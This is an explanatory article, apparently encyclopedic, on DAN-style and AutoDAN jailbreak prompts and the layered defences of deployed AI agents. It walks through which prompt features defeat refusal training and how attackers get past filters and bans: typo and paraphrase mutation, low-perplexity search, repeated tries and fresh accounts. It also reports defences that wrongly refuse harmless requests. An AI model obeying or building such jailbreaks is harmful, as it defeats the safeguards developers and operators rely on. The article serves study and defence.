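# Jailbreak prompts in the style of DAN and AutoDAN, and the defences of deployed AI agents

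## What jailbreak prompts are and how deployed agents are defended

A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to make a language model do something its developer has trained or configured it to refuse, such as helping with fraud or weapons. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known handwritten kind of jailbreak prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), spread in 2022 and 2023 and asks the model to play a character who has no rules. AutoDAN, which researchers introduced in 2023, is an automated search that produces readable prompts of the same sort by trying variants and keeping those that work better.

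A successful jailbreak of a chatbot produces text. Companies now also connect models to browsers, mailboxes and computers so that the models can carry out tasks, and have added defences beyond the models' training. Whether a jailbreak works therefore depends on how many of those defences it has to pass, and on how the tester counts successes.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often call jailbreaking "prompt injection", and Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this. The two differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break a rule set by the developer or by the operator, the company that runs the product. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads while working for the user.

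Suppose a bookshop configures its assistant to talk only about books. A customer jailbreaks it by asking it to play a food critic who has never heard of the rule, and so gets restaurant tips. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an equally mild example of prompt injection, in which a user asks a shopping assistant to put 20 apples in the cart, but an outsider's interference leads it to put in 10 bananas.

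Sources use the term "jailbreaking" differently. Mao and colleagues call their banana case "agent jailbreaking". OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, according to a summary on a site run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. It is still useful to distinguish jailbreaking from other prompt injection, because a defence against one may not work against the other. For example, a pop-up that requires the user to approve each email protects them against instructions planted by a stranger, but not against a jailbreak, because the user approving the email is the attacker.

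### From chat model to agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse, run code, send messages or change files. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in the request, looks up what it needs, reasons, plans, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and evaluates its own output before starting again. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and a chat model answers in one pass without looping.

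Agents also differ in how much they may do on their own. The survey grades them from Level 0 to Level 3. A Level 0 system only recommends, Level 1 is a copilot, Level 2 needs approval at critical points, and Level 3 works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The level describes the authority people have given the system, so the same model can be used in a Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent.

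A jailbreak of an agent therefore leads to actions as well as text. Someone who gets a chat model to draft a fraudulent letter still has to find the addresses and send it, whereas an agent with email access can do both, possibly before anyone has read the draft. Shahriar and colleagues add that the underlying model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools and memory, so an agent may be both easier to jailbreak and more harmful once jailbroken.

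### One request and the defences it meets

An agent for office work might have access to its user's mailbox and customer list. One user might ask it to find last month's unpaid invoices and send each customer a reminder. Another might use the same channel to ask it to bill people for goods they never ordered, presenting the request as fiction.

Jailbreak prompts first reach an input classifier, a separate model that checks incoming text and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Its main advantage is that it works before the agent has done anything. However, it checks only the request, and a story, a code or a series of innocent-looking parts can hide the request's purpose. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 272 studies, that external checks may miss concealed intent, and that checking one message at a time is not enough when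 the attacker spreads the purpose over a conversation.

Input checks also block some harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. Hong and colleagues tested a deliberately crude filter, little more than a list of forbidden words, on six hosted models. It cut harmful answers from 26.6% to 9.9%, but also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 69 percentage points. Trained classifiers are meant to be more selective, but Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wide safety margin and that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses.

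Next, the software joins the message to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions about what the agent is for and what it must leave alone. The operator can include details that no model developer could know, such as that this agent writes only to existing customers. The system prompt cannot guarantee that the model follows these instructions, because the model receives them, the user's message and any documents it opens as one stretch of text. Willison (2026) reports that Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from a user's.

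Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers commonly include attacks in this training, a practice the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls almost ubiquitous among state-of-the-art models. Refusal training is the only defence that uses all the context available to the model, including the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, and it can respond to meaning where a filter matches words. But the model cannot check a user's story, and some people who ask for a scene about invoice fraud really are writing one. It also usually has no record of earlier requests from other users, or from the same user under another account. Training makes the model likely to refuse a harmful request but does not guarantee that it will.

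If the fiction works and the model begins to write the false invoices, an output classifier checks what it has produced. The disguise may matter less here, since a request in code often has to produce a plain, usable answer. The classifier cannot judge well an answer that is harmless on its own and harmful only in combination with others. Hong and colleagues point out that output checks cannot undo tool actions that have already run, so a classifier that waits for the agent's final reply is too late to stop the emails. It has to check each tool call before execution, and the review lists weak filtering of these calls among the known flaws of deployed systems.

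Ordinary software outside the model enforces limits on tools and permissions. To send an email, for example, the model produces a tool call, a structured instruction that the software can carry out or block. If the agent has no access to the payment system, no prompt can give it access. But the software doesn't check the purpose of an action, so the agent can still send a false invoice to a permitted address.

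Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb for limiting agents. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, or can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data, and Meta relabelled the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". He also describes two controls in OpenAI's Atlas browser: a "logged out mode" that keeps the user's credentials away from the agent, and a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. When he tried watch mode on GitHub and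 a banking site, it did not seem to switch on.

All of these measures were a response to prompt injection. They only partly carry over to jailbreaks, where the user is hostile and can lift some of the restrictions. Those set by the operator still apply.

The last defence is monitoring, in which the provider keeps records of use, searches them for abuse and bans accounts. This is the only defence that works across conversations and users, so it can detect a hundred variants of one request even if each looks innocent alone. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote in October 2025 of "rapid response systems" for blocking attack campaigns. Willison thought this was a real advantage of a central provider, but noted that it comes too late for the first victims of a new attack. Monitoring also lets a company check claims that its model has been jailbroken. SecurityWeek reported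 that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5, the company reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Such a review can find only what the search recognises, and a banned user may come back under another name.

Developers layer these defences because each has weaknesses, an approach known as defence-in-depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The 2026 edition finds that robustness has improved but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

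### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated test and judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most papers count harmful questions rather than attempts, and many score a question as a success if any response to it succeeded, however many responses there were.

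Hong and colleagues conclude that a success rate belongs to a whole configuration and not to an attack method. They write each result as a set of five items: the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of questions and the judge. AutoDAN is a good illustration. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one version of it with the same 50 questions against three small models whose files anyone can download, and scored the answers in three ways:

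| Target model | No refusal phrase in the answer | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 16% | 46% |

The study's results for AutoDAN vary so widely that some could be quoted to call it harmless and others to call it irresistible. This spread matters more than the exact figures, which deserve little weight because the study did not repeat the full experiment or validate its judges independently.

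Reported success rates depend heavily on the judge. In the same study, attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 final answers, Vicuna had simply translated the request back into English. Even with better judges, the result can depend on which prompt accompanies the answer. Hong and colleagues gave one such judge the same saved answers twice, once with the original question and once with the attack prompt, and the success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

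A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the safe answers, so the measured failure rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46% and the second system wrongly appears safer.

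Jailbreak success rates vary between target models, and a low rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety. In tests by Hong and colleagues with no added defence, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 49.2%, averaged over the same 16 attacks, though the worst single attack still reached 41.8% on GPT-5.2. The small model Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the harmful questions when the testers asked them plainly, but only 24.8% on average after an attack had rewritten them. In some cases it could not work out what the rewritten question was.

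An attack's success rate also depends on how it is configured. Some attacks use a second language model to write the prompts, and changing only that model raised one attack's success rate from 27% to 61% against the same target. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, complain that papers often report only an attack's best configuration, so defenders can't tell how typical that result is. They propose publishing the gap between the best and average success rates, along with the share of questions that at least one configuration gets the target to answer.

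The number of tries affects a jailbreak's reported success rate and is perhaps the easiest factor to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for a rival. The first method was given 392 responses per question and the second was given one. They also took 160 questions from another benchmark and asked Llama 2 each one 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original benchmark, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had reached less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate methods add little to asking the same question repeatedly.

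Another problem with those 160 questions is that many were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activity, the reviewers judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it. Answering harmless questions raises a model's measured rate even though there is nothing wrong with answering them.

Finally, tests of a defence can be static or adaptive. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack in response to the defence, and usually produces far higher attack success rates.

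### Repeated attempts

If each jailbreak attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% by the 100th. If a defence reduces p to 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000.

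Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, unchanged, 100 times each. On a single try, none of the three judges had recorded a success. Over 100 tries, the language-model judge recorded at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. A uniform 0.7% chance of success per try would produce the 50% figure, but the data don't show that the chance was uniform.

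The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success and the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of the next. Often neither condition is met. Suppose 100 requests have an average chance of 1% per try. If every request has a 1% chance, about 63 of them succeed within 100 tries each. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one request has succeeded after 100 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found many requests with a chance close to zero, so real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. A classifier that blocks a text once will also mostly block the identical text again. The formula with an average p therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same text. If the attacker learns from each failure, p rises and the formula underestimates his success.

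Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If, for illustration, each failed try carries a 5% risk of losing the account, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), about 17%, of succeeding before he is banned, however many times he is willing to try. With ten accounts in succession, his chance rises to 84%. The value of a ban therefore depends largely on how well the provider can recognise the same person when he returns with a new account.

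People also assume independence when they multiply the miss rates of several defences. Two classifiers that each miss one attack in ten will jointly miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. If the same disguise gets past both, the second adds no protection against it.

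## The DAN prompts of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users were sharing DAN prompts before the year ended. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) names the inventor as Walker, a 22-year-old student who gave only his first name and who posted his prompt on Reddit that December. Other members of the forum had been making ChatGPT act as a computer terminal or a "mean girl", and some were making deliberately evil versions of it. Walker wanted a neutral character that ignored the restrictions. He spent about an hour and a half testing it, according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first DAN guide to 15 December but credits a different Reddit user, so the authorship is not quite certain.

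ChatGPT's main defence against DAN was its refusal training, and OpenAI was updating the model every week. Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, though the company declined to comment on DAN. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for stepping out of its role and would "die" at zero. The threat worked even though no user could carry it out. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained to The Washington Post that the model produces likely next words, and a likely reply to a death threat is a frightened and obedient one.

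The people who wrote these prompts mostly described them as a game or a protest. One told Getahun that he wanted to see how popular his post would get. The person who wrote DAN 3.0 agreed that OpenAI should have filters but thought they had become too restrictive. By April 2023, Fortune (2023) was describing a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors, with its own website, Jailbreak Chat. Sharing the prompts on public forums also helped OpenAI, which could read them there.

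### What the prompts have in common

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites and sorted them by strategy. 218 asked the model to simulate a different AI system, and 141 asked it to play a character or act out a scene. Another 42 specified the form of the answer, 10 gave an innocent reason for the request, and 37 combined several strategies. At least four out of five prompts therefore relied mainly on some kind of pretence.

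A typical DAN-style prompt describes a character exempt from the rules, repeats the point several times and forbids the character to refuse. Yu and colleagues took one prompt that worked on three commercial models and changed it piece by piece to find out which parts mattered. Renaming the AI character made little difference, which fits the many near-copies of DAN in circulation under other names. Removing either the character's lack of scruples or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half, so a filter that looks for the name "DAN" would miss the parts that make the prompt work.

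The prompts are also long. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that they averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. It is less clear whether length itself helps. Yu and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation between length and success, while Shen and colleagues found a slightly weaker one that was not significant. Shen and colleagues' test covered only 55 prompts, too few to confirm an effect that small, so the two results hardly conflict.

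Most jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones, which is a more serious problem for defenders. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collection of prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter strict enough to catch DAN by its subject matter would also block many of these harmless requests.

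### Why role-play could override refusal training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for the failures of safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak prompt can make them conflict. Playing a character is a harmless instruction, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model plays the character. DAN prompts also tell it to begin its answers with the character's name. Once the reply has begun in the voice of someone who never refuses, a refusal would be an odd continuation of a kind that rarely appears in the training text. Instruction-following and word prediction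 now both favour an answer, with only the safety training against it.

To test this, Wei and colleagues varied single features of simple attacks on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests. An attack that made the model begin its reply with an eager phrase worked on seven requests (22%), but on only two (6%) when the phrase was a plain greeting. Another attack, which told the model not to use the usual language of refusal, worked on eight (25%), but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the number of requests is small.

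Mismatched generalisation means that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. A model learns languages, codes and formats in its general training that may never appear in the examples that teach it to refuse. It can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without recognising it as one to refuse. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand them.

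Wei and colleagues use DAN as an example of competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation probably contributed too, because each fix seems to have trained ChatGPT to refuse one version of the prompt but not the next.

Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They tried four popular role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat, three of which worked on GPT-4 for between 50% and 75% of requests. On Claude, three of the four never worked and one worked on 9% of requests, although the paper's text gives the rate for all role-play as zero. A drawback of this protection was that Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside one of these prompts. The protection was also narrow, since at least one of the other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

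Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either cause. The conflict between goals is built into the training objective, which rewards the model for staying close to its original predictions even as it learns to refuse. New abilities also add to what safety training must cover. They argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block an encoded request it can't read. Their evidence was indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the details of their training. The explanation is still in use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

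In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models whose files are public while the models played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The largest difference between roles was how closely each resembled the model's default character, the helpful assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other characters. Keeping it within the normal range made persona-based jailbreaks less effective without reducing the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers a model towards the assistant character but ties it there only loosely. If the same was true of ChatGPT in 2022, DAN only had to move the model to a character that did not refuse requests, rather than overcome the assistant's refusals one by one.

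### The prompts in circulation

Shen and colleagues made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts that people were sharing. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of these, or about 9%, as jailbreak prompts. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

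Most contributors were amateurs. The jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, and 632 of those shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts refined and posted prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Until August 2023, most jailbreak prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September, websites that collect prompts supplied at least three quarters of them.

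The researchers then grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 families, which they called "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller families circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and came from 24 accounts each. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread family, which stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

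To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large families, 55 in all. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, then asked each model every question five times with each prompt. This gave 13 × 30 × 5 × 55 = 107,250 samples per model. The table shows the share of questions answered without a jailbreak prompt, with the average prompt and with the most effective one.

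| Model | No jailbreak prompt | Average prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five prompts had attack success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. How well known a prompt was did not reliably indicate how dangerous it was. Of 129 prompts from smaller families tested on GPT-3.5, 16 also exceeded 95%.

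The first column is high because OpenAI's policy at the time also restricted political campaigning and personal legal, financial or medical advice, which the models often gave freely. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying but only 0.7% of those about fraud. With jailbreak prompts, the fraud figure rose to 63.2%, while the lobbying figure fell to 89.6%, partly because some of the characters declined work that did not suit their role. The averages therefore understate the prompts' effect on questions the models usually refused. Small differences in the table mean little, because ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, judged the answers and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.

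Yu and colleagues measured much lower success rates on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, between 20% and 29% depending on the strategy, even though they counted any reply other than a refusal as a success. They used different questions and had people judge the replies, so the figures cannot be compared directly.

These success rates do not measure how current products perform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down two of the models in the table, the GPT-3.5 version in September 2024 and the GPT-4 version in March 2026. It scheduled the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which Shen and colleagues tested next, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by November it no longer listed that version among the models awaiting retirement. But the comparison between defences that faced the same prompts is still useful.

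### How the defences fared

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version resisted the prompts no better than the March version, with an average success rate of 67.1%. On the November version, the average fell to 10.3%, and 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 10%.

However, the model's answers to questions without a jailbreak prompt had hardly changed. It still answered 41.6% of the prohibited ones, so asking directly was now about four times as likely to get an answer as using an average jailbreak prompt. With the blocked prompts attached, the model refused even to add one and one. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the question.

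The researchers then altered the prompts. The most effective original prompt had a success rate of 47.7% on the November version. With random typing errors in 5% of the words, the best result rose to 77.8%, and with errors in 10% it rose to 85.7%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 60.0%, and having a language model paraphrase them raised it to about 70%. The gains across all 55 prompts were smaller, and the average success rate reached 38.8% at most. They typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to improve on a prompt's original result.

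A static test of the November version, using the prompts as published, would have found an average success rate of about 10%. A very simple adaptive test found almost four times that. Blocking known wordings is still worth doing because it stops everyone who copies a prompt without changing it. Known jailbreaks can also work on newly released models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted 11 that worked on Anthropic's Fable 5 on its first day. But such a block protects only against prompts the defender has seen, in roughly their original form. It misses prompts that circulate privately, and changing a few letters can be enough to get a public prompt past it.

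External moderation tools, which check a conversation from outside the model, did not depend on recognising particular jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues tried three of them with the March version of GPT-3.5:

- OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies the model's answer, lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points.
- OpenChatKit's moderation model, which looks at both question and answer, lowered it by 3.0 points.
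- Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which has a language model check the question first, lowered it by 1.9 points.

OpenAI's tool did much better against the most effective prompt, cutting the success rate by 43.1 points, while the other two again cut it by only about 3 and 2. Its largest reductions there were on medical and legal questions, possibly because several of the strongest prompts also demand swearing, which makes a classifier more likely to flag even tame advice as abusive. Shen and colleagues suspect that training data limited what the tools could recognise. In one case, ChatGPT suggested kinds of racial slur a user could write, but its answer contained no explicit hate speech, so a classifier of offensive language would have little to detect.

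A defence could also monitor the model's internal state. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how models acquire bad characters, found a single internal feature that responds strongly to jailbreak prompts based on a persona. When one such prompt was compared with a harmless one, the feature responded more strongly to the jailbreak about 96% of the time. Typing errors should matter less to such a detector, because it responds to the role the model is taking on. An attacker who knew of it could still look for prompts that do not activate the feature.

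### How easily people write new prompts

A list of known jailbreak prompts would protect a model for longer if new ones were hard to write. Yu and colleagues tested how hard it is by asking 92 volunteers, all of whom had used ChatGPT before, to each get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The volunteers could make as many attempts as they liked but had no examples to copy. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking as low and half as high, and half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

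Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking outright, and the model refused every time. Many then made small changes, such as telling it to ignore its restrictions, but these also failed. Some never succeeded, while others came up with role-play and false pretexts on their own. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experienced participants, who tended to borrow from known prompts. Several novices claimed that they needed the fake story to protect someone from harm, a pretext that was not in the researchers' collection of 448 prompts. Everyone who used this pretext got at least one detailed answer.

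Experienced participants did better overall and more often succeeded in several different ways. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, although with 46 people in each group the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants rated their own expertise, and none was over 45.

The task probably made success easier. In Yu and colleagues' other tests, jailbreak prompts worked best on misinformation, and a fake news story is close to ordinary fiction, so the result may not carry over to requests that developers guard against more closely. For this task, though, even failed prompts were often nearly good enough. When the researchers had a language model rewrite 766 of the participants' failed prompts, 729 of the rewritten versions worked.

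## AutoDAN and the filter for unnatural text

People wrote the DAN prompts by hand, so new ones appeared only as fast as someone could think of them. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG ("greedy coordinate gradient"), a program that generates jailbreak text. It adds a short string to a harmful request and keeps altering the string to make the model more likely to comply. The search does not favour readable text, so the string usually ends up as gibberish made of word fragments and stray punctuation. Defenders could look for this gibberish without judging what the request was about.

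### How a perplexity filter works

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising a whole text is. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text of t tokens as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

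Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

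A filter that averages perplexity over a whole request can miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long one. Eighty tokens of prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 44. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring the text in short pieces and blocking the prompt if any piece is above the threshold.

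In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on GCG prompts, using five small models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. The plain filter let through 1% of the GCG prompts on one model and none on the other four, while the windowed filter let through none on any of the five.

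The plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of harmless instructions. The windowed filter flagged 9% on average, ranging from 2% to 16% depending on which model did the scoring. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable in a product, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other checks instead of blocking them.

Alon and Kamfonas looked at which harmless prompts had high perplexity in a collection of about 175,000. They were mostly single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English, and some had perplexity ten times higher than GCG prompts. Because GCG prompts are long, the researchers trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 369 machine-generated prompts in their test, and ten of the 14 it missed were leftover placeholder strings that do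 not work as attacks. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreak prompts.

A perplexity filter therefore offered no defence against DAN, which consists of ordinary sentences. But in the summer of 2023 a defender could still hope to stop both kinds of attack by filtering out the gibberish and blocking each handwritten prompt as it appeared on forums. Jain and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which GCG also had to keep the perplexity of its prompts low. Only about a fifth of the prompts got past the windowed filter before the attack stopped working, or about a third when the added string was shorter. The researchers attributed this to the weakness of the available search methods for text and left open whether someone would find better ones, which two teams did the following month.

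### Two attacks called AutoDAN

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search that starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and keeps the text readable. The name is short for "automatically generating DAN-like prompts".

They then tested the handwritten DAN prompt, GCG and AutoDAN with and without a perplexity filter. The table gives the results for two of the three models they tested. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

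| Target model | Attack | Perplexity | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Handwritten DAN | 23 | 34% | 34% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 1,532 | 97% | 39% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 46 | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 2-7B | Handwritten DAN | 23 | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 2-7B | GCG | 1,028 | 45% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | AutoDAN | 54 | 61% | 61% |

The filter made no difference to AutoDAN. Perplexity depends on how predictable the words are, and a well-written harmful request can be as predictable as a request for a recipe. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch AutoDAN's prompts would block many ordinary users. GCG did better on Vicuna here than in Jain and colleagues' test, where almost none of its prompts passed the filter. Both teams took their threshold from AdvBench, so the difference probably comes from the model that scored the text or from the GCG prompts themselves.

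Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the same name, *AutoDAN*, to a different attack. It generates text without a handwritten starting prompt and is designed to make that text both readable and effective. The results still resembled handwritten jailbreak prompts. Some moved the request into an invented world, a foreign language or program code, while others added many instructions about the form of the answer. Zhu and colleagues link the first group to mismatched generalisation and the second to competing objectives, the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues had described.

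Vicuna, the model that guided the search in these examples, may have picked up some of these weak points from people. Its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and some of those may well have contained jailbreak prompts. People and the program may still have discovered some of the same weak points independently.

Zhu and colleagues set their filter's perplexity threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. With this filter in front of Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate on new requests fell from 96% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. The text that AutoDAN added had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

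*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found the same pattern in a simpler setting, where the forbidden output was the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated the original attack strings from natural prompts, but strings from an attack adapted to the filter had much lower perplexity than natural prompts. A defender could also flag text with unusually low perplexity, but an attacker who knew this could aim for the normal range.

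The filter is still useful because it takes little compute and blocks attacks like the original GCG. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint that jailbreak attacks now have to satisfy, but attackers have shown that they can do so.

### How far the results carry over

Both AutoDAN papers measured attack success partly by checking answers for refusal phrases. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 answers by hand and found that this method overstated success by 9% to 15%, depending on the model.

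Liu and colleagues compared the method with the majority verdict of five people on 50 answers that Llama 2 gave to GCG prompts. Both counted seven successes, but they agreed on only 76% of the answers, so they had just one success in common. The method missed the other six that the people counted and wrongly counted six more. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 90% of the answers, so the team used it as a second judge. By its count, AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests with Vicuna and 66% with Llama 2, close to the figures in the table.

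The test set-up may affect the results more than the choice of judge does. Nguyen and colleagues' version of AutoDAN had a success rate of only 4% on Llama 2-7B when judged by refusal phrases, against 61% in the original paper. Liu and colleagues had removed Llama 2's system prompt in their tests, and they acknowledge that the search does poorly when the model has a robust one. It is unclear whether this explains the gap, but it suggests that an ordinary system prompt can defend against this attack better than a perplexity filter can.

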